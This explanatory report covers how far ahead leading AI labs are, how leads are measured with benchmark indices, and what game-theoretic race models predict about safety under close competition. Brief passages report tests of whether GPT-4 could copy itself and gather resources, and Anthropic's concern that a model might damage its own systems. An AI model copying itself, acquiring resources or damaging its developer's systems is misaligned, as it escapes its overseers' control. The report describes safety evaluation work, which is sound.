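# How far ahead is the leading AI lab, how long do leads last, and do narrow leads bring less cautious releases?

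## What is a capability lead, and why might its size matter?

A capability lead is the advantage that the strongest developer of AI models has over the next strongest. These developers, called labs, are companies or units of companies that train their own large general-purpose models, which can write, program and analyze documents without a separate design for each task. Three labs have led since 2023: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, a unit of Google, which makes Gemini. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, are behind them.

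The field is small partly because entry is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Part of that money buys compute, the computing power needed to train and run a model.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as answering science questions or repairing faults in a program, with a fixed way of scoring the results. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on one benchmark or several combined. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that a single benchmark gives a narrow picture of what a model can do and saturates quickly, meaning that the best models soon score close to the maximum and the test stops separating them. Some groups therefore combine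 many benchmarks into one number, as the research group Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has no maximum score.

Which lab leads depends on the test and the date. On October 27, 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its index, which gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50. Arena, where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, ranked the models differently for November 9–15. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on that week's votes, Gemini 4 Argon and another Gemini model shared first place within the margin of error, and Claude Opus 5.5 came fourth. Artificial Analysis ran Opus 5.5 at a higher effort setting than the one on Arena's list,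 which may explain some of the difference.

The frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached at a given date. This definition excludes models that labs have built but not released.

### From training to release

To build a model, workers first collect, clean and filter data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. Bengio and colleagues write that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, the lab trains the model further on selected material and rewards good answers, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. It alternates this training with tests until it is satisfied with the results. Engineers then build the model into a product with a chat window, web access and filters against harmful requests.

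At some point along this path, the lab's own staff start using the model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment when only the developer has access. They think labs have strong motives for it, because a model that can do part of an AI researcher's job helps to build the next model, and keeping the best system private gives rivals less information. They expect that some systems will only ever be used inside the lab.

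Safety testing overlaps with this work. Staff and outside specialists try to get the model to give dangerous help, or watch for harmful behavior that nobody asked for. The lab may then give limited access to chosen customers or partners before general release, when anyone can sign up. It usually also publishes a system card, a document describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The order and length of these steps vary considerably, as two cases show.

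OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. It then had more than 50 outside experts probe the model. One group, the Alignment Research Center, checked whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective at it. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public on March 14, 2023, about seven months after training ended.

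The release of Claude Mythos Preview went differently, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very strong, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own computer systems. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behavior before letting staff use it widely. Staff received an early version on February 24, 2026. In testing, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On April 7 Anthropic published the system card but limited access to partners who would use the model to defend software. It had never before published a system card without releasing the model generally. The partners were already using the model to find and fix bugs while ordinary customers had no access. In June Anthropic released a newer model in two configurations,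 Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI dates Fable 5 to June 9.

A model's release date is the day outsiders could first use it. The capability existed weeks or months earlier, and the delay varies between labs and between models. This affects any lead measured by release dates. For example, one lab might release a model exactly a year before a rival releases an equal one. If the first lab held its model back for seven months and the rival held its own back for one, they finished the models 18 months apart. If the delays were reversed, they finished six months apart.

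Ranking labs by their generally available models can even put them in the wrong order. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's best such model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.55 on the ECI, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.91. That put Anthropic second, but it also had Mythos Preview in-house, which it described as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6. OpenAI may have had an unreleased model too. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, updated 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out on April 23, among the models that labs appear to have used internally before release.

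### Three questions about one lead

People who ask how far ahead the leading lab is may want to know how large its advantage is, how long its current model will remain the best, or how long the lab itself will stay in the lead. The answers can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows.

Take two labs, Alder and Birch, and a single leaderboard. Birch starts the year with an older model that scores 96. Four releases follow.

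| Date | Release | Score | Months as top model | Margin over the other lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | Alder 1 | 100 | 3 | 4 points |
| April 1 | Alder 2 | 104 | 3 | 8 points |
| July 1 | Birch 1 | 105 | 1 | 1 point |
| August 1 | Alder 3 | 110 | 5 | 5 points |

Alder is ahead for eleven of the twelve months here, usually by a clear margin. A typical model lasts only three months at the top, which makes the contest look closer than it is, and one of the changes at the top is Alder replacing its own model.

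If Alder instead ships the improvement from Alder 1 to Alder 2 in four monthly updates of one point each, starting in February, the typical stay at the top drops from three months to one, even though Birch is no closer than before. Frequent changes at the top can mean that rivals are catching up or that labs have switched to smaller, more frequent releases, and an observer can't tell which from the count of days alone.

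If Alder instead held its last model back until December 1, Birch would lead by one point for five months. If Alder had the model ready in July and used the extra time for safety tests, Birch would have led for so long because Alder was cautious. This makes it harder to find out whether leads affect caution, since delays for safety testing also change how long leads last.

The same divergences appear in real records. According to a study that Epoch AI published on July 2, 2026, OpenAI's o1-mini held first place on the ECI for 96 days from September 2024, until OpenAI's o1 displaced it and held first place for another 98. OpenAI therefore led for more than six months, although each model led for only about three.

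Counting the days a model stays in first place can miss how much its lead shrinks, as happened in the spring of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro took first place on April 23 and still held it when the study appeared. Its score of 161.29 was at first 5 points above that of Anthropic's best generally available model. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the difference to 3 points on May 28, and Claude Fable 5 cut it to 0.29 on June 9, within seven weeks of the lead's start. That difference was far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

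The most quoted result of that study is that GPT-4 stayed on top for 352 days, while the median time on top for later models was about seven weeks. The Decoder's news report *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives two readings of this result: rivals needed a long time to match a model that was an outlier at launch, and competition has become much fiercer since. It also says that the jumps between leaders now come faster and are smaller. The smaller jumps are a reason to be careful with the second reading, since Alder's monthly updates would also shorten the median.

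### Why the size might matter

A lab with a large lead can spend another two months on tests, or wait until a safeguard works, and still release first, while a lab with a rival close behind may lose its place by doing the same. If first place brings customers and investment, the lab with the narrow lead has a reason to stop testing sooner, and its rival, which can anticipate this, has a reason to hurry too. Researchers have built formal models of this kind of race, starting with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), and in one version the leader's level of safety depends directly on its distance from the runner-up.

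In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI named the risk of "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards" and gave it as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch. It also recruited forecasters with good track records to estimate how the way it released GPT-4 would affect the race. They predicted that a further six months' delay and a quieter announcement would each slow the race.

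Racing could do harm even if no lab skipped any tests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the competition to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), argues this using a toy model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In that model, a developer is safe only while the level of capability it can handle safely stays above the level it has reached. Safety researchers raise the level it can handle partly by working with current models. If racing halves the time between generations of models, researchers have half as long to work with each one and make less progress before the next arrives. The harm in this argument comes from the overall pace, so a narrow lead matters only to the extent that it makes labs speed up.

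A wide lead also may not make a lab more cautious, because the lab decides how to use the extra time. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic in which the labs furthest ahead use their best models to automate their own research and so pull further ahead. A leading lab that believes this has a reason to use its extra time to move faster. A lab also acts on the lead it thinks it has. It can measure a rival's released models but has to guess how capable the unreleased ones are, so a lab with a comfortable lead on every leaderboard may still believe a competitor is close behind.

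An opposing view is that a narrow gap could make mutual restraint easier. Two labs that are level give up about the same amount if both wait, and neither can be confident of winning if both rush. A lab that is far ahead has less to gain from a bargain, because it would give up a race it expects to win in return for restraint from competitors who do not threaten it. On this view, a narrow gap is a good time for an agreement, provided that each side can check on the other. That condition is demanding, because a lab also gains most from cheating in a near tie, when a small hidden step is enough to take first place, and outsiders cannot easily see internal models.

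Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor *Against racing to AGI* treats a race to the bottom as inevitable. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on limits, and *Against racing to AGI* argues directly for cooperation. OpenAI's Charter, which the GPT-4 system card quotes, goes further. It commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This trigger depends on how close the other project is to success, and the commitment doesn't cover two labs that get there at about the same time.

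## What do race models predict when rivals are close?

A race model is a mathematical game. The modeler gives each competitor a few choices, assigns a payoff to every outcome, and looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no competitor would gain by changing only its own. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, a leader with a narrow lead takes fewer precautions than a leader with a wide one. Later models weaken this prediction, and in one of them a leader takes more precautions when its lead is narrow.

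### How the lead sets the leader's safety

In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Lowering its safety level by 0.1 therefore raises a team's score as much as 0.1 more capability would.

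The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The parameter e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Now take two teams that both know each other's capability, and let Δ be the gap between them. The leader's safety level follows from the follower's temptation to overtake:

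1. The leader chooses a safety level s. To beat it, the follower has to make up the whole gap by dropping precautions, so its own safety level must be just below s − Δ.
2. If the follower does this, it wins, and its expected payoff is about s − Δ.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
4. Overtaking pays if s − Δ is larger than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e and still win, so it has no reason to go lower. Once the gap Δ reaches e, the leader can take every precaution and still win. When the gap is smaller than e, the probability of disaster is 1 − Δ/e, which falls steadily as the gap grows.

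With e = 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80%. The follower could win by cutting its own safety level to 0.1, but its expected payoff would then be 0.1, the same as if it let the leader win (0.2 × 0.5). With a gap of 0.4, the leader's safety level rises to 0.8 and the probability of disaster falls to 20%. With no gap, neither team takes any precautions.

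The follower is less careful than the leader in both cases, with safety levels of 0.1 and 0.4. The follower loses the race, so its carelessness never causes a disaster here. Its carelessness matters only because the follower would win if the leader became any more careful.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach this point gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the other. If both start at full safety, only the follower has a reason to cut at first, since the leader is already winning. The leader then cuts to get back in front, and this continues until the follower would rather lose than take more risk.

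### Why more information can raise the risk

The leader can only respond to a gap that it knows about. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know less.

If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, all teams choose the same safety level, s. A team that cuts s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1.

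If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. More capable teams are more careful because they expect to win anyway. The size of the lead doesn't affect the leader's safety level, because the leader can't see how far behind the others are.

The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No capability known | Own capability known | Both capabilities known |
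|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. In the first two rows, it is highest when they know their own and each other's. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, so the winner is careless only if every team is weak. When they also know each other's, two strong teams that happen to be close will cut their precautions too. As µ grows, the chance that all teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close. In the last row, weak teams are common, and knowing every team's capability is safer than knowing only one's own, because teams often learn that they are far enough apart not to need to cut precautions.

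Extra competitors also affect the risk by narrowing the gap between the best two teams. With n teams, that gap averages µ/(n + 1), so it shrinks from µ/3 with two teams to µ/6 with five. When all capabilities are public, adding a team always raises the risk.

AI labs fall somewhere between these cases, since they can measure their rivals' released models but not their unreleased ones. A strict test of the model would therefore need the gap the leading lab believed it had when it made its decision.

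### What happens when the better team can lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, so when two teams are level even a tiny cut in safety decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. Their competitors are two states developing a dangerous military technology, but the payoffs are the same as before. Luck now plays a part, and a number m, which they call decisiveness, sets how small that part is. If a competitor's performance (its capability minus its safety level) is k and its rival's is k′, its chance of winning is

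e^(mk) / (e^(mk) + e^(mk′)),

where the e in this formula is the mathematical constant 2.718… and has nothing to do with enmity.

A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

The difference is largest when the two sides are level. A close rival is then a reason to cut corners only if the cut noticeably improves the odds of winning. The model's payoffs imply that two equal competitors who know they are equal choose a safety level of 2/(m × enmity), up to a limit of 1. With enmity at 0.5, they keep full safety as long as m is 4 or less, drop to 0.4 at m = 10, and approach zero only as m becomes very large.

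Competitors who learn each other's capabilities may therefore find that they are far apart and ease off the race, or find that they are close and cut their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example with high enmity in which public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI labs were publishing their capability results while still investing significantly in safety research, which the older model does not predict. They suggest that moderate uncertainty about the path of the technology is enough to stop close rivals from racing to the bottom on safety.

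The value of m is hard to estimate for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is a variation on an existing one, and low when researchers still have to search for an idea that works. In their example, the atomic bomb, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and American spending on the bomb rose sharply, while safety received a smaller share of the effort. If this applies to AI, a close race should be more dangerous when labs improve their models by adding compute to known methods than when they depend on an uncertain new method.

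Emery-Xu and colleagues also give an example of a leader that thought it was behind. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

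They also consider what happens if the loser can cause a disaster too. This seems closer to the AI industry, where the second-best lab also releases models. A weak competitor then has some reason to be more careful, because its precautions matter even if it loses. But each side now gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, which still slow it down. This second effect is stronger, so overall risk rises.

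Enmity can reverse the effect of the gap between rivals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states use a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. The follower waits until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a larger gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

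### When the leader can stop and wait

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each competitor chooses its safety level once. But AI labs release models every few weeks or months and can respond to each other in between. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their development speed at any moment, from a pause to full speed. They ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. They wrote the paper shortly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026.

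A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk does not fall as the firm moves further above. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Carlsmith's toy model also compares capability with a safe level, but it lets racing slow safety research, whereas this threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do.

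Fudenberg and Koh focus on two patterns of behavior. In the racing pattern, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader advances a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. If the firms are level and on the threshold, they move along it together. If they are level and slightly above it, both pause, but if they are too far above it, both race because waiting would take too long.

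Which pattern can last depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger in one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms do better by racing together than by pacing together, so permanent pacing cannot last.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing is so dangerous that a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.
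- Between the cutoffs, both patterns are equilibria. Each firm does best by pacing if that leads to joint restraint, and by racing if its rival will race whatever happens.

In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them, so both patterns are possible. The leader is on the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1. If the rival will never stop racing, the leader gets 0.3448 per unit of its current profit by racing too and 0.3396 by waiting for the rival to catch up before resuming, so it races. If the rival would join it in pacing after catching up, their formulas give the leader about 0.370 for waiting, so it prefers to wait.

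By the same formulas, if the leader is 0.5 ahead instead of 0.1, waiting is worth only about 0.337, because the follower needs longer to catch up and the leader gives up a larger advantage. Racing is still worth 0.345, so the leader no longer waits on the threshold. In this example, waiting beats racing forever only while the lead is below about 0.29. More generally, Fudenberg and Koh prove in their appendix that a wider gap never makes the leader more willing to stop in the pacing equilibrium.

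Armstrong and colleagues predict the opposite. In their model, the leader uses a wide lead to take more care over safety. Here, the leader holds back to reach a lasting truce, and gives up less by doing so when the rival is close. The follower also has a reason to hurry, since slowing down would make the leader less willing to wait for it. The result supports the view that near-equals can restrain each other more easily, but only if the danger is high enough and each firm expects the other to respond. Where both patterns are possible, the model does not determine which one the firms will settle into.

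Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. Before the rival notices, a firm that secretly moves to full speed gains a lead of (1 − g) times the delay, where g is the slower pace as a fraction of full speed. If g is 0.5 and the delay is six months, the firm gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work. At middling levels of danger, the slower pace lasts only if the delay is short enough. Independent evaluators working inside the labs could effectively shorten the delay by reporting on internal progress.

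Rivalry can also make warnings about danger fail. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, two labs each have a private system for detecting serious risks and decide whether to share its evidence. A lab may suspect that its rival is exaggerating a danger to slow down its work. Both labs also wait for too high a level of risk before acting, because they fear losing their place in the race. A warning is most believable when the lab receiving it is close to being able to check it independently.

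### How much faster competing labs might go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the harm from competition. In its model, three labs are moving from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to devote to making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

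Racing labs take 18 months to make this transition, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 6%. If one lab alone cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used as a worked example. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research and sets the strength of the contest to match. If the transition took less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of contest would lead labs to spend that share. Labs' safety effort is fixed in the main model, compute grows regardless of what labs do, and each lab keeps its research share constant.

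The labs also cannot see and respond to each other's leads during the race. Gan's result is therefore about the danger of competition in general, and doesn't directly show whether a narrow lead is worse than a wide one. It does suggest that the number of labs matters, since two racing labs would take almost 28 months and four would take less than 15.

### Who works harder, the leader or the follower?

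Early economic models of research races mostly treated them as contests for a patent. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader makes a greater effort than the follower and that effort rises as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reached the same result in a two-stage race. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm stays in the race only if it has some chance of becoming the favorite. But *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003), which let firms build on what they had already learned, found that under some conditions the firm behind works to catch up.

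*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) tested such ideas on disk-drive makers and found that firms behind the leader innovated more. The pattern was weaker where there were many entrants or where firms built drives for their own use, as one would expect if rivalry was the cause. Another possible reason is that a new product takes sales from a firm's own older products, so an established firm has more to lose by launching it. Igami, using data on disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998, estimated that this explains at least 51% of established firms' delay relative to new entrants. The same could apply to an AI lab whose current model is selling well.

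None of these patent-race models includes a choice about safety. They predict how hard firms work, and a lab could respond to a close rival by hiring more engineers or buying more compute without shortening its tests. Faster releases alone are therefore weak evidence that a lab is being less cautious.

### What the models predict for AI labs

Some of these predictions can be compared with the labs' releases since GPT-4:

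- If Armstrong and colleagues are right, the leading lab should become less careful when a rival visibly closes the gap, and more careful when its lead widens. In the pacing equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh, a wider lead should make the leader less willing to wait.
- The follower should cut corners first. It chooses the lower safety level when both sides know their positions in the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, and it never pauses in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern. A leader that knew it was ahead and cut its testing before any rival did would count against the first two models. In practice, the leader might have believed that a rival had a stronger model in-house.
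- The leader's caution should respond to news about rivals. A competitor's surprisingly strong release should have more effect than an equally strong model that nobody outside the competitor knows about.
- Close races should do more damage to caution when progress is predictable, as when labs scale up known methods. When success depends on an uncertain new idea, Emery-Xu and colleagues expect less corner-cutting even between equals.
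- Work should speed up when labs draw level. Harris and Vickers expect the leader to work harder than the follower, while Lerner's disk-drive makers innovated more when they were behind.

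## How is a lead measured?

In race models, the gap between competitors is a known quantity. With real labs, researchers have to estimate it from test results, and their answer depends on which tests they count and how they convert score differences into months. For one Chinese model in July 2026, a single analyst's estimates of the gap ranged from about six weeks to eleven months.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index, step by step

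Benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single benchmark can compare GPT-4 with a model from late 2026. The ECI links benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. Suppose one model was tested on an old benchmark, A, and a newer one, B, and a second model was tested on B and a very recent benchmark, C. Their scores on B make their results on A and C comparable.

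The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out in full, starts from an equation for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope and e is a constant, about 2.718. The formula is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

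On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 155 should score 73%, and a model at 160 should score 88%. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 130 and the same slope, they should score 99.3% and 99.8%. The gap in capability is the same, but a few faulty questions in the easier benchmark could hide it.

Nobody knows C, D or α in advance, so the researchers estimate them all together:

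1. They collect scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and by July 2026 the index drew on more than 50 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and takes other results from labs and benchmark makers. If a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example at different effort settings, the index uses the highest, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes. Models with fewer than four benchmarks get no score.
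2. A program sets every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1. It then adjusts them all to make the squared differences between expected and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty on extreme values. A benchmark ends up with a high difficulty if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it.
3. The researchers fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would change no expected score, and neither would doubling them all and halving every slope. Two fixed points settle the matter. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

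Only differences between scores mean anything, then. A ten-point gain should be equally impressive at any height on the scale.

The approach resembles item response theory, which exam researchers use to estimate ability and difficulty together from answers to single questions. The ECI instead uses each benchmark's average, a difference that *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) also points out. Labs often publish only the average, so this lets Epoch AI include many more tests. However, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the index, even though no model's answers had changed.

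The equation also assumes that one number can describe a model. This works fairly well, since on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the expected scores accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in actual scores. But some of the errors follow a pattern. Several Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than expected on GeoBench.

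### Other ways to rank models

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version of its index is a weighted average of nine tests. A set of long office projects counts for 15%, for example, and a set of 1,000 difficult exam questions for 10%. These weights are a judgment about which work matters. Artificial Analysis runs every model under the same conditions, which Epoch AI can't do for results it takes from elsewhere. But the index can't go above 100, so points become harder to gain near the top.

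Scores also can't be compared directly after a benchmark changes its tests. On August 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 63 points. In late October, after a change of tests, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Comparing the two scores would suggest that the frontier had moved backward.

Arena, the leaderboard where users vote on anonymous answers, turns the votes into ratings similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. Under the standard Elo formula, a model rated d points above another wins 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, or 64% for a difference of 100 points. The ratings measure what people prefer to read or use, which can differ from how hard a problem the model can solve. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize opinions on social media for a similar reason. They think these mostly reflect how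 pleasant a model is to work with, because few of the people posting give it hard enough problems.

The evaluation group METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The original measurements used software tasks. Human working time is a unit that anyone can understand, while *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the ECI as using many more benchmarks but having a less meaningful unit.

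The two measures still agree closely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that a model's capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a lab with a five-point lead would have a model that could handle tasks about twice as long as its rival's could.

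### From points to months

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two kinds of time gap. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the best models were as capable as the follower's are now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to match today's best models.

The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady rate. Suppose the leader is 6 points ahead and has been gaining 1.5 points a month, while the follower gains 1 point a month. The backward-looking gap is 6/1.5 = 4 months and the forward-looking gap is 6/1 = 6 months. Past scores show the first, but the second is a forecast.

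Labs improve in jumps, so the follower's score rarely matches that of an earlier frontier model exactly. One solution is to bracket the lead by finding the last frontier model that scored below the follower and the first that scored above it, then counting the time since each.

Take the top two labs, for example. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, and it scores 158.27 in Epoch AI's table. That falls between the scores of two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Pro (157.91, released March 5) and GPT-5.5 Pro (161.29, released April 23). Anthropic's best generally available model was between 1.1 and 2.8 months behind OpenAI's. Drawing a straight line between the two OpenAI models gives an estimate of about 2.6 months, though no model existed at the points between them.

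The alternative is to fit one trend line to the frontier's scores and another to the follower's, and measure the time between them. scaling01 prefers this method because it doesn't depend on which two models happen to be adjacent and it shows whether the gap is growing. But the answer depends on the shape of the curve, and a smooth line hides sudden changes, such as a breakthrough by the follower.

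A bracket depends on the date it is measured. The backward-looking gap is smallest on the day the follower releases a model, then grows by one day every day until the follower's next improvement.

### How far behind was Kimi K3?

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It also came first on a leaderboard for designing web pages. Some people concluded that China had caught up.

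scaling01 calculated the backward-looking gap to the US frontier on two indices. Epoch AI had not yet published a score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 computed a preliminary ECI of 155.53 from the first available results.

| | Artificial Analysis index | Preliminary ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Last US frontier model below Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 (May 28) | GPT-5.3 Codex (February 5) |
| First US frontier model above it | Claude Fable 5 (June 9) | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 5) |
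| Bracket | 1.22–1.61 months | 4.37–5.29 months |
| Estimate within the bracket | 1.48 months | 5.27 months |
| Gap between trend lines | 2.89 months | 6.08 months |

The columns differ mostly because they are based on different tests. Agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time, and Kimi K3 was good at those. The ECI also included difficult mathematics. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

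scaling01's own calculations give an idea of the size of this effect. Before the first ECI results came in, scaling01 had predicted Kimi K3's ECI from its Artificial Analysis score, using the usual relation between the two indices, and got 158.33. The directly computed score was almost 3 points lower. Kimi K3 was weaker on the ECI's tests than models with its Artificial Analysis score usually are.

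The two indices also give different dates for when US models reached about Kimi K3's level. Even with a score of 158.33, Kimi K3 would have been about four months behind on the ECI, because GPT-5.4 Pro had come close to that score in early March. On the Artificial Analysis index, no US model passed Kimi K3's level until June.

The ECI figure is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. The 90% confidence interval for Kimi K3's score ran from 153.87 to 158.21. Based on the dates in Epoch AI's table, the bottom of that range would put Kimi K3 more than seven months behind, and the top would put it between 2.8 and 4.4 months behind. Small revisions can also change the estimate. By August, a revision of less than half a point had raised GPT-5.3 Codex to 155.85 in the table, from just below Kimi K3's preliminary score to just above it. If Kimi K3's score had stayed the same, its estimated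 lag would have grown from 4.4–5.3 months to 5.3–7.1 months.

To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 used a harder target, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on April 7. Anthropic had published a score for the model on its own version of the ECI, and that score converts to about 161 on Epoch AI's scale (90% interval of 158 to 166). The trend for all Chinese labs reaches 161 on March 7, 2027, eleven months after the announcement. The trends for the two fastest labs, Moonshot and Z.ai, reach it after 8.6 and 8.8 months.

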